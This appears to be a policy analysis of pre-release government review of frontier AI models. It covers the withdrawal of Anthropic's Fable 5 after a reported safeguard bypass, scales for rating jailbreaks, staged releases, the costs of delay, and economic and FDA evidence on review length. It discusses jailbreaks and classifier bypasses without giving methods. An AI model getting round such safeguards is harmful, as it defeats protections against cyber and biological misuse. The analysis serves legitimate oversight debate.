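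CNAS's criteria suggest that Anthropic did not simply choose a convenient test. Four days before Anthropic outlined its scale, CNAS proposed judging jailbreaks by how many kinds of request they work on, how dangerous the unlocked content is, how many people could reproduce them, and whether they work for one answer, a whole conversation or a long task the model does by itself. CNAS calls this last criterion depth. Like Anthropic, it would give a low rating to content that is already available elsewhere. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for depth, although AISI was achieving greater depth in its last two days of testing before launch.

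0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, another existing scale, would rank jailbreaks quite differently. It comes from a bug bounty programme for AI models and scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10, with 40% of the score based on how many developers and models a technique affects. A jailbreak that worked only on Fable 5 would lose most of those points, even if Fable 5 were the only model capable of serious harm. The scale is useful for ranking techniques that threaten the whole industry, but it is a poor guide to whether one company should withdraw one model. Governments and developers would have to agree on what a scale is for before they could agree on the scores.

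### Why a cleared model can still go offline

If testers had found Amazon's bypass in May and Anthropic had fixed it, someone would still have found another. Anthropic had planned for that. In its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it said it would keep business customers' data for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks after release. A longer review can make bypasses rarer or harder to find, but a government that treats any bypass as grounds for withdrawal will soon have grounds again. After the order, Anthropic said that such a standard would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer.

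Government approval did not protect Fable 5 either. Commerce had tested the model, and Anthropic says officials approved the launch. Three days later, Commerce imposed the controls under a different power, and the voluntary scheme did not make its earlier tests binding. A three-month review would have ended with the same kind of informal approval. The officials who ran it might have been more confident in the safeguards and slower to react to Amazon's call, which is a benefit, but they could still have issued the order.

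A staged release did not keep Mythos 5 out of the shutdown order, even though Anthropic had given the model only to vetted Glasswing partners. Amazon's bypass was irrelevant to Mythos 5 because the cyber safeguards it got around were not switched on for those partners. The narrow release does seem to have helped Mythos 5 return a few days sooner than Fable 5.

An agreed procedure for acting after release would have addressed the problem more directly. In its objection to the order, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair process set out in law and based on technical facts. It did not ask for more time to test. If Commerce had first been required to have evidence that Fable 5 gave attackers something new, or to try a narrower remedy, Anthropic might have kept the model running while it built the new classifier.

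### Two staged releases: Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6

Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in early April 2026 and gave it to about 50 Glasswing partners. It had no plans for a general release until it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

By May 22, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Techzine reports that Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs by itself, 400 of them high or critical. On June 2 Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released Fable 5 to the public.

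Repairs went much more slowly. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that by May 22 Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, and that only 97 of the flaws, about 6%, were confirmed as patched. At that pace, the rest would have taken close to two years, although the pace presumably picked up as maintainers worked through reports they had only just received. The count also leaves out fixes that companies made to their own software. Anthropic said that checking, reporting and patching flaws, rather than finding them, now held defenders back. A longer Glasswing period would therefore have helped mainly by giving people more time to make repairs.

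A longer staged release would have revealed much less about Fable 5's safeguards than about the model's capabilities. Glasswing partners were using Mythos for security work, which Fable 5's classifiers exist to block, and Anthropic was still developing those classifiers at the time. Two months of staged release gave the company good evidence about what the model could do, but little about how well the public version would resist a jailbreak. To learn that, Anthropic would have had to give a limited group the model with its safeguards on and encourage them to attack it.

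The restricted release also led to the earlier quarrel over who could use Mythos. With access limited to fewer users, each decision to admit one could be disputed.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 was closer to a trial of the public product. The company showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities in advance, then started a limited preview on June 26 at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that around 20 companies were included. OpenAI told the government who they were. It wanted to learn whether the models' safeguards withstood misuse and whether they interfered with legitimate work.

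Commerce approved the public release after CAISI ran more tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*. OpenAI announced the release date late on July 7 (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*) and released the models on July 9, after a 13-day restricted preview. Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6* says this was the first time a frontier model had waited for US government approval.

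It is unclear what those 13 days achieved. Press accounts of the approval mention no particular flaw that CAISI found or OpenAI fixed, and OpenAI had been strengthening the safeguards since before the preview. The UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 that seem more serious than Amazon's narrow bypass of Fable 5, yet OpenAI still released the model to the public with the government's approval. Officials were evidently willing to accept imperfect safeguards when they had taken part in the decision and the developer was still making repairs.

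OpenAI accepted the arrangement but said in its announcement that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company agreed to the request because it thought this was the surest way to a wide release within weeks, and because it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for later models. The Decoder noted that even after the launch, the US had no binding standards for releasing such models.

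GPT-5.6 shows that a developer and the administration could hold a model back for about two weeks and then release it, without a legal order and without cutting off a product the public had started using. But officials might have left GPT-5.6 alone even without the preview, so the case does not show that the preview prevented a shutdown. They had no public quarrel with OpenAI as they did with Anthropic, and they regarded rival models as less dangerous than Mythos. No major investor is known to have called the White House about a bypass that week. Two weeks before OpenAI made its decision, it had also watched Anthropic lose its two best models overnight, which gave it a strong reason to cooperate. The administration was still trying to end its dispute with Anthropic and had little to gain from starting another.

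There have been too few releases to separate the effect of staging from the effects of the company, the timing and the politics. A better test would be a case where the government reviews and clears a model, the public starts using it, and an outsider then reports a narrow bypass like Amazon's. If officials tested the claim against other models and asked for a repair, that would be good evidence that earlier review makes sudden shutdowns less likely. Fable 5 came fairly close to this case, and officials shut it down.

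## What does a longer review cost?

Shutdowns are rare, but a review delays every model that goes through it, including the safe ones. Executive Order 14409 lets developers give the government up to 30 days with a model before release, and an earlier draft would reportedly have allowed 90, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. The developer loses sales in that time, while customers wait longer for a better product and security teams for a better tool. The rules may favour large companies over their smaller rivals. Some people in Washington also worry that delay will help China.

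### The developer's lost sales

Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year and a new model would add 10%, or $5 billion a year. A 30-day delay would cost about $411 million, or $14 million a day, and a 90-day delay would cost about $1.2 billion. If the developer released five such models a year and each one waited 30 days, it would lose about $2 billion, or 4% of the original $50 billion.

The 10% is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. Revenue also overstates the loss, because the developer doesn't have to pay for running a model that customers can't use yet. If the review overlaps with the developer's own final tests, it adds fewer than 30 days. But the overlap may be small, since Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. The loss could also be larger than estimated, because a customer who moves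 to a rival during the delay may not come back.

### Thirty days in the life of a model

AI companies replace their models so quickly that 30 days is a large part of the time a model spends as the newest in its line. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). The date for Fable 5.2 comes from claudefa.st's *Every Claude Model*, an independent guide that lists no other Fable or Opus versions between the ones shown.

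| Model | Released | Next version | Days as newest | 30 days as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | Opus 4.6 | 73 | 41% |
| Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | Opus 4.7 | 70 | 43% |
| Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 42 | 71% |
| Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | Opus 5 | 57 | 53% |
| Opus 5 | July 24, 2026 | Opus 5.5 (September 22) | 60 | 50% |
| Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 84 | 36% |
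| Fable 5.1 | September 1, 2026 | Fable 5.2 (November 9) | 69 | 43% |

OpenAI releases models at a similar pace. It released GPT-6 Astra nearly two months after GPT-5.6 became generally available, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. Thirty days would therefore be just over half the time that GPT-5.6 was the company's newest model.

These shares overstate the harm if every model goes through the same review. If Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 had each come out 30 days later, Fable 5 would still have been the newest model for 84 days. Customers would have received each model a month later but would not have lost a third of its useful life. The shares apply in full only when reviewers delay one model and not its successor.

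That could easily happen if the review covers some of a company's models and not others. Opus 5.5 came out 21 days after Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says it performs at the same level on most work. If reviewers had held Fable 5.1 for 30 days and let the cheaper Opus 5.5 launch on time, customers would have had little reason to want Fable 5.1 when it arrived. A 90-day review would have been worse, because Fable 5 was the newest model in its line for only 84 days.

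The June shutdown kept Fable 5 from the public for 18 to 20 days, and a full 30-day review would have kept it back for longer. A delay before launch is less disruptive, since nobody has built the model into their work yet, but the developer would face one with every major release.

### Customers and security teams

Developers plan launches months ahead and coordinate them with their customers' projects, so a delay can push back work at many companies. TechTarget expects the effect to be limited in the near term and thinks many businesses would accept a modest delay in return for better security and reliability.

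How much a delay hurts customers depends on what the new model offers. On the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid remote work, Fable 5.1 scored 17.9% and Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A month's delay could matter a great deal to someone whose work Fable 5.2 can do and Fable 5.1 can't. Other releases mostly save money. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5, so a customer spending $1 million a month on Opus 5 would pay about $400,000 more if Opus 5.5 arrived 30 days late.

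A delay can also keep people on an older model that has worse safeguards or behaves worse, and so may be riskier. Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards interrupt coding sessions about 60% less often than Fable 5's, and Opus 5.5 scored better than other recent Claude models on nearly every measure of misaligned behaviour, according to claudefa.st.

Security teams have a particular reason to want new models early, because attackers can use other tools while a review is under way. In Anthropic's test of whether a model can rediscover known software flaws, Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3% and Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6%, which gives some idea of what security teams would miss. Trusted partners with early access avoid this problem, but Axios reports that, as of August, it was unclear who would qualify under the government's scheme, or whether any foreign governments would. A small hospital or a local water company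 is less likely to qualify than a large bank, and may have fewer security staff to manage without the model.

### Costs that revenue leaves out

The sum above leaves out how a delay affects the developer's position against its rivals. On FrontierSWE v2, a coding test, Anthropic reports scores of 56.3% for Fable 5.1, 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 69.9% for Fable 5.2. Holding Fable 5.2 for another month would have kept Anthropic behind OpenAI on that test for that month. Falling behind matters less if every company waits equally long. But *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that the scheme will probably apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but that SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part.

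Uncertainty about the launch date may cost more than the delay. A company that knows its model will spend 30 days in review can book computing capacity, brief customers and plan advertising around the launch date. It can do much less if it does not know whether the review applies. The threshold for covered models is classified, and developers were asking to be told early whether the models they were building would be covered, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI delayed its latest tools while officials finished writing the scheme, Ramkumar reports.

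A developer that has set aside chips to run a new model still pays for them during a delay. But it can usually use them to run its existing models, train the next one or do more safety testing, so idle computing capacity is probably a smaller problem than it first appears. The waste is greatest when the delay comes at short notice and the developer has no other work ready for the chips.

The review also takes time from scarce government staff. By May 2026, CAISI had agreements with all five major US developers but no permanent basis in law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Between June 9 and November 9, Anthropic released eight models, counting the smaller ones. Reviewing each for 30 days would have meant 240 days of review in five months, so reviewers would usually have had one or two Anthropic models to test at once. If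 all five developers released models at that rate, about eight reviews would be going on at any time.

The current scheme is narrower, since it covers only the most capable closed models. The three Fable releases would have needed 90 days of review in total. That looks manageable for one company, but reviewers who spend a month on each minor update will have less time for a model with new capabilities.

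### Who uses the model during the review?

While the public waits, the developer may already be using the model for its own research and programming. A longer review can therefore widen the gap between the models AI companies can use and those available to everyone else. It also leaves fewer outsiders able to notice problems. Developers sometimes choose to delay public release themselves. At the end of September 2026, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being and restricted who could use it, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

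Press reports suggest that a company's own staff might lose access during a government review. The claim comes from Axios, whose sources said in August that employees "would be limited from accessing models" for the 30 days. The models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) takes this to mean that the developer's staff would face some kind of restriction. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI — but they're classified* (2026) repeats the claim but relies on Axios.

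"Limited" is weaker than "banned". Axios does not say how strict the limit would be, and outsiders can't check because the White House has not published the rules. A complete ban seems unlikely, because engineers would need to use the model to fix whatever the reviewers found. The scheme is also voluntary, and a company could object to terms that stopped its research.

If the review does limit internal use, the limit makes it safer but also slows the developer's work. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July involved an unreleased model, so there is a good case for controlling internal use. But a developer that relies on its newest model to write code and run experiments would lose some of that work for a month, which could delay the next model as well. The limit would also come late if companies submit models that are nearly ready for release, because their staff may have been using them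 for weeks before the review starts.

### Do the rules favour large companies?

Twenty-eight organisations, ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked President Trump on September 9, 2026 to publish the review scheme. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that sharing the rules only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. It warns that this could entrench the largest developers' models and lead to regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules for their own benefit.

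The complaint is fairly well supported. In *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, Gold (2026) reports that officials briefed a select group of companies in August and generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the talks. Gold also reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the framework. A company that hasn't seen the rules can't design its tests around them or plan for the delay. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports a further worry that companies may decide not to take part because they know too little about what they would be agreeing to.

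Lisa Falzone of the security company Athena Security told TechTarget that a federal review could become a meaningful sign of trust for business customers. Companies outside the scheme would then lose sales even if their models were just as safe. Nolan reports that some open-weight developers fear this, because customers may prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Larger companies can also withstand a month's delay more easily, since they have other products to sell in the meantime.

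Selective early access can put start-ups that build products on other companies' models at a disadvantage. During the GPT-5.6 preview, the government was "approving access customer by customer", according to a memo from Sam Altman quoted by The Information. A start-up whose competitor got early access would have been about two weeks behind. Officials who choose customers can favour companies they know, even without meaning to, and a small company has few ways to appeal. Altman told staff that approving customers individually was "not our preferred long term model", according to Engadget's *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*.

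The government might make this role permanent. Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek report on a CNBC story, says a new mechanism could give the White House a decisive say over which companies get early access. A White House official told CNBC that cooperation was voluntary and that developers still decided when and how widely to release their models.

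The usual reply to the worry about small developers is to exempt them. In its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation recommended in May that the government choose which developers to review as a proxy for choosing which models. A rule that names only the largest developers, or sets a high revenue threshold as the AI Kill Switch Act does, would spare most start-ups any delay. The current scheme already has much of this effect because it excludes open models and, according to Axios, will probably also leave out many companies with less advanced systems. Nolan notes that excluding open-weight models could even help companies trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles than the leaders.

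Exemptions don't help a company that outgrows them. A start-up that finally builds a model good enough to compete with OpenAI's would face its first review, while OpenAI's staff would have been through several. Publishing the rules would reduce this problem with very little downside. The executive order classifies only the capability tests and the threshold, and the coalition accepts that officials may need to keep some parts of the scheme secret.

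So competition is a strong argument against secret rules and customer lists approved by officials, but a much weaker one against review itself. In its letter, the coalition does not ask the government to stop reviewing models. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to have it tested, provided it knows what the tests involve and how long they will take.

### Would delay help China?

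The Blaze argues that each 30-day pause gives China more time to steal from American companies and perhaps overtake them. Reporter.gr reports that David Sacks called the Chinese model Kimi K3 "worrying" in July and warned that the US could lose its lead if there is too much bureaucracy.

Chinese developers make most of the leading open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that those models trail by four to seven months in cyber abilities. The researcher Nathan Lambert estimates a gap of six to nine months for open models in general, according to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). A 30-day review would use up a quarter of the lead on the shortest estimate and a ninth on the longest, which is enough to take seriously but would not by itself put China ahead. A 90-day review would use up three quarters of a four-month lead.

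The loss would also happen only once. If every US model came out 30 days late, the gap between public US and Chinese models would shrink by 30 days and then stay there, as long as US developers kept improving their models at the same rate. They might slow down if their researchers could not use the newest model during reviews, or if lost sales left less money for training. That risk is a better reason to worry about the limits on staff use than about the release date.

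The effect of a delay also depends on what the lead is for. US officials have access to the model during the review, so intelligence agencies can learn what it can do before the public gets it. The delay mainly affects commercial competition. Senate Democrats say American companies are already turning to cheaper Chinese models, but the senators blame the administration's lack of clarity rather than the length of the review, according to Fortune (2026). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked for "clear rules, not constantly changing dictates". The Stimson Center similarly says foreign governments may avoid American AI if they think Washington could cut them off without warning.

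Releasing a model early can help China too. In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of developing Kimi K3 by distilling Fable 5, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*. If a Chinese developer trains its model on a US model's answers, it cannot start until it can get those answers, so delaying the US release also delays the Chinese copy.

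Given the dates, this accusation is unlikely to fully explain how Moonshot built its model. Because of the shutdown, Fable 5 had been publicly available for fewer than 20 days when Kimi K3 launched on July 16. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers late in training, but it must have done most of the work by other means unless it had earlier access.

### What delay buys

The main benefit of a longer review is that defenders have more time to fix software before attackers can use the new model against it. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that security teams prepared for AI-assisted attacks during the two months or so between the announcement of Mythos Preview in April and the public release of Fable 5 in June.

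Thirty days may not be enough to fix much. In the first six weeks or so after Mythos Preview came out, open-source maintainers patched only about 6% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. At that pace, another 30 days would have produced roughly 65 more patches. The Stimson Center notes that the people who patch software often cannot keep up with the reports they already have. It argues that governments should put more money into repairs and resilience and less into restricting access. More money for maintainers would also help them fix more flaws during each day of delay, so funding repairs and delaying release can work together.

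Defenders can use the review period to find flaws only if they have the model. Government testers who keep it in a secure facility for a month may find some, and the June order creates a clearinghouse for dealing with software vulnerabilities found with AI. But the testers are unlikely to find as many as the roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing, which know their own systems and can repair them. A 30-day delay improves security much more if trusted partners get access on the first day of the review.

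Early access for defenders also matters more than delaying public release when the threat comes from open-weight models. Suppose an open-weight model with the same abilities will arrive in six months. Defenders who get the closed model today have six months to prepare, even if the public gets it next week. Delaying public release protects them only from attackers who would have used the closed model, and its safeguards should already stop many of those.

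Delaying a release helps defenders most when the model can do something new. Even the Stimson Center, which generally opposes restricting access, accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind. By contrast, delaying Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, cheap model released when much stronger ones were already public, would probably have hardly helped defenders at all.

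Developers also benefit from the delay. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the voluntary review would be risky, particularly if someone raised safety concerns after release. Taking part does not guarantee protection, as Anthropic's experience in June shows, but it may make officials less likely to act suddenly.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, selected organisations got the model first, Business and Pro customers began to get it a day later, and Plus subscribers followed within hours, according to 9to5Mac's *GPT-6*. Such a short staged release does very little harm to the developer and its customers, but it gives defenders almost no time to patch anything.

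## When is it better to check first, and what do other industries show?

Checking first is most worthwhile when a harm would be large, hard to undo and hard to make the developer pay for, and when testers have a fair chance of finding the problem in time. Economists worked out most of this by studying accidents, toxic waste, drugs and aircraft. Their theory explains what a review is good for, but nobody has the figures for AI needed to calculate how many days one should last.

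### Making companies pay for harm

If companies were liable for all the harm they caused, meaning they had to pay for it, they would have good reason to test carefully without being told to. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) names four factors that determine whether liability works better than safety rules set in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

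Some of these considerations favour liability for AI. Developers know more about their models than officials do, and a review costs money for every model, while a lawsuit costs money only after something goes wrong. Others favour review before release. A model could help cause more damage than its developer could pay for, and the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used.

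*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows why the threat of a lawsuit can leave a company taking too little care. A company compares the cost of extra care with what it expects to pay after an accident. It pays only if someone sues, and never more than it owns. Suppose a release could cause $100 billion in damage, the developer has $40 billion, and there is a 50% chance that the victims would sue. The developer would expect to pay $20 billion if that happened, a fifth of the damage, so it would take too little care.

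In Shavell's model, regulators can't see how much risk each company poses, so they set one standard for everyone. That standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the riskiest. Combining regulation with liability usually works better. The government can then set a lower standard than it would with regulation alone, because the fear of lawsuits pushes the riskier companies to exceed it. But if companies expect to pay for very little of the harm, liability stops affecting what they do, and regulation alone works just as well.

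Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also recommend combining regulation with liability, for a different reason. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if a court finds that it was not careful enough, and it may not know beforehand how much care the court will expect. It may do too little, because the court might not hold it liable, or too much, because each extra precaution makes liability less likely. A minimum standard can correct the first mistake, and here too it can be lower than it would have to be without liability. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, added a mild assumption that the argument needed. Kolstad and colleagues' 1987 working paper gives genetic engineering as an example of a technology for which nobody yet knows the right level of care, and frontier AI is at least as good an example.

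This suggests that government review should be fairly narrow. Courts can handle most everyday harms from AI, since a large developer can afford to pay for them. The case for a government check is strongest for harms that would bankrupt the developer or that nobody could trace to it, such as a biological attack or a wave of intrusions into critical infrastructure.

### Approving and withdrawing a product

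Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, compare liability with a government's powers to approve a product before release and to order its withdrawal afterwards. In their model, nobody knows at the start whether the product is good or bad for society. Testing it before release costs money but hurts nobody. After release, people learn about it for free by using it, but a bad product harms them while they learn.

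An ideal regulator would keep track of how confident it is that a product is good. With invented numbers, it might approve the product at 90% confidence, give up on it below 40%, and keep testing in between. Once the product was on sale, it might withdraw it only if confidence fell below 60%. At 75% confidence, this regulator would keep testing an unreleased product but leave a released one on sale. Henry and colleagues prove that the confidence needed to keep a product on sale is never higher than the confidence needed to approve it.

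Amazon's finding could therefore have been a good reason to delay Fable 5's launch but a poor reason to take it offline three days later. The comparison is weaker because withdrawal is permanent in the model, whereas Fable 5 came back in under three weeks. A short suspension does less harm than a permanent ban, so officials could reasonably order one on weaker evidence.

In this model, a company left to itself would release its product at once and never withdraw it, because it earns the same whether or not the product does harm. The best way to restrain the company depends on how much a good product would benefit everyone else. If others would gain little, the regulator should use liability to stop the company from persisting with doubtful products. If others would gain a great deal, liability might discourage the company from developing something valuable, so the regulator should drop liability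 and approve products somewhat more readily.

Governments seem to follow this pattern. Makers of ordinary products need little approval but face a serious risk of being sued. Drug makers must run clinical trials but are rarely liable, and aircraft makers fall in between. A drug takes 12 years on average to get from pre-clinical testing to US approval and a medical device takes three to seven, but the Boeing 737 MAX passed its tests in less than two. Governments may follow the pattern and still get it wrong. The US had let aircraft makers do much of their own certification since 2005, similar to how AI developers do most of their own testing. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people before regulators grounded the aircraft in 2019.

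The power to withdraw a product also affects what companies do before release. If testing is cheap, a company that might have to withdraw its product will launch later than one that faces a comparable risk of being sued, because waiting postpones the day it might lose the product. The June shutdown may have made AI developers more cautious in this way, but they would know better what to test for if they could predict what would trigger another order.

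A regulator can even have good reason to promise not to reopen a decision. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) shows when such a promise makes sense for activities, such as company mergers, that are costly to undo and whose effects become clear only afterwards. A blanket promise would be unwise for AI, because people keep finding new jailbreaks and building new tools after a model is released. A promise not to withdraw a model over something the reviewers already knew about would be much safer, and it would give developers something in return for waiting.

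### When a mistake can't be undone

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes the best-known economic argument for going slowly. It considers how fast an economy should adopt a technology, such as generative AI, that speeds up growth but may turn out to have disastrous uses. Some industries that adopt the technology will be unable to go back, so an industry should adopt it only when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the chance that disaster strikes now, times the chance that the industry is stuck with the technology, times the value of what it would lose. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so more industries should adopt over time.

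In Acemoglu and Lensman's worked example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance would fall to about 8%. The damage in each industry is one to five times its output, and half of the industries using the technology can't switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. The more powerful technology should be adopted more slowly because the example assumes that the damage grows with the technology's abilities. When the possible damage is small compared with the benefits, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

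These timescales of decades apply to a whole economy and are little help in deciding how many weeks to spend reviewing one model. The paper's more useful suggestion is to keep a technology out of the areas where it could do the most harm until the risk looks lower. Fable 5's classifiers do something like this for cyber and biology requests. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that faster adoption can be best if such measures prevent misuse.

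They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose that using an AI system for a year brings $1 million in benefits and, if the system is harmful, $3 million in damage. If nobody learns anything from using it, it is worth using only when the chance that it is harmful is below a third. But if a year of full use reveals whether it is harmful, people can stop if it is and continue if it is not. If the second year counts almost as much as the first, the system is then worth trying even when the chance that it is harmful is nearly a half.

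That result holds only if adoption can be reversed. If adoption is permanent, Gans finds a reason for caution much like Acemoglu and Lensman's, though limited early use can still be worthwhile because people learn from it.

Frontier models partly fit both situations. Testers can measure hacking ability in a laboratory, so delaying release to test for it helps. But they can't easily find very rare failures, which show up only in wide use. It therefore makes economic sense to release a closed model fairly early, perhaps to a limited group, once testers have checked for the worst dangers. The bar should be higher for an open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw it after release.

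### How long should a review last?

A simple model shows how these considerations affect the length of a review. Let t be the number of days, c the daily cost of delay, p the chance that the model has a serious flaw, and L the loss avoided by finding the flaw before release. Let λ be the daily rate at which testing finds it. The total expected cost is:

ct + pLe^(-λt)

The first term is the cost of waiting, which grows every day. The other is the expected loss from a flaw that the testers have not yet found, which shrinks as they work. One more day costs c and reduces the expected loss by about λpLe^(-λt). The review should stop when these are equal, which gives the best length:

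t* = (1/λ) ln(λpL/c)

If λpL is smaller than c, even the first day costs more than it saves, and the best length is zero.

Suppose that c is $14 million, the daily revenue lost by the $50 billion developer in the earlier example, that p is 5%, and that λ is 1/20. Testers would then need 20 days on average to find a flaw, with a 78% chance of finding it within 30. All these inputs are invented, as are the three values of L:

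| Loss avoided (L) | Expected cost with no review | With 30 days | With 90 days | Best length | Expected cost at best length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $100 million | $442 million | $1,261 million | None | $100 million |
| $20 billion | $1,000 million | $643 million | $1,271 million | About 25 days | $636 million |
| $100 billion | $5,000 million | $1,536 million | $1,316 million | About 58 days | $1,087 million |

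In the $20 billion case, a 30-day review is almost ideal, while a 90-day review is worse than none. In the $100 billion case, 90 days is better than 30. The best review length therefore depends heavily on the size of the possible loss, which is the input people know least about.

Whether a model is reviewed for a few weeks, several months or not at all matters much more than the exact number of days. In the $20 billion case, any review lasting 14 to 40 days costs at most 10% more than the minimum.

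Better testing would help more than adjusting the length of the review. If testers needed only five days on average to find a flaw, the best review in the $20 billion case would take 13 days, and the expected cost would fall from $636 million to $256 million. If they needed 100 days, the best length would be zero, because each day of waiting would achieve too little to justify its cost. A long review can therefore be a poor choice for a dangerous model that nobody knows how to test, and such a model may need tighter access or stronger safeguards instead.

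The model also shows why developers may test too little. A developer that expected to pay less than 28% of the $20 billion loss would save money by skipping the review. The developer in the liability example expected to pay 20% of the damage, which is below that threshold.

The formula omits several factors that affect the best review length. It counts only the developer's lost revenue as the cost of delay. In the $20 billion case, the best review length would fall from 25 days to about 12 if customers lost as much as the developer, or if testers could never find half of the serious flaws, however long they looked. It would rise to about 39 days if security teams had access during the review and their repairs offset half the daily cost.

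The formula also assumes that testers find flaws at a steady rate, although they often find the most in the first few days. It ignores the time repairs take and the harm done by false alarms. It also fixes the length of the review in advance, whereas the regulator in Henry and colleagues' model stops when the evidence is good enough. A real review could likewise end early if the tests went well and continue if testers found something worrying.

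### What happened when drug reviewers had deadlines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has weighed speed against safety for decades. In 1992, drug companies agreed to pay fees towards its reviews, and the agency agreed to work to deadlines. It later promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or within six for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

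*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compares drugs approved shortly before a review deadline with drugs approved at other times. About 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on a drug's label, compared with 3% of the others.

The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, an agency official added that the FDA makes the great majority of its approvals on deadline day or shortly beforehand. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard professor, then corrected the data. He admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his new figures as 15% of 88 drugs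 approved near a deadline (about 13 drugs) and 5% of 226 others (about 11). The difference is probably too large to be chance, but with so few cases, a few corrections can change the result noticeably.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that decisions piled up just before deadlines, and again linked time pressure to later safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the study contained clear errors and ignored other differences between the drugs. When they corrected for both, the link was no longer statistically significant. The FDA's critics may discount this reply because Clark Nardinelli was an economist at the agency during the 2008 dispute, but its objections are about data and method and don't depend on who made them.

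Even if Carpenter is right, his results are weak evidence for longer reviews. He compared decisions made under deadline pressure with other decisions, not short reviews with long ones. A drug approved the day before a 10-month deadline may have had more review time than one approved after eight months. His results suggest that reviewers may clear a doubtful product to avoid missing a deadline. For AI, this is a reason to let reviewers extend a deadline when they have found a specific concern, and to check whether approvals cluster just before the deadline.

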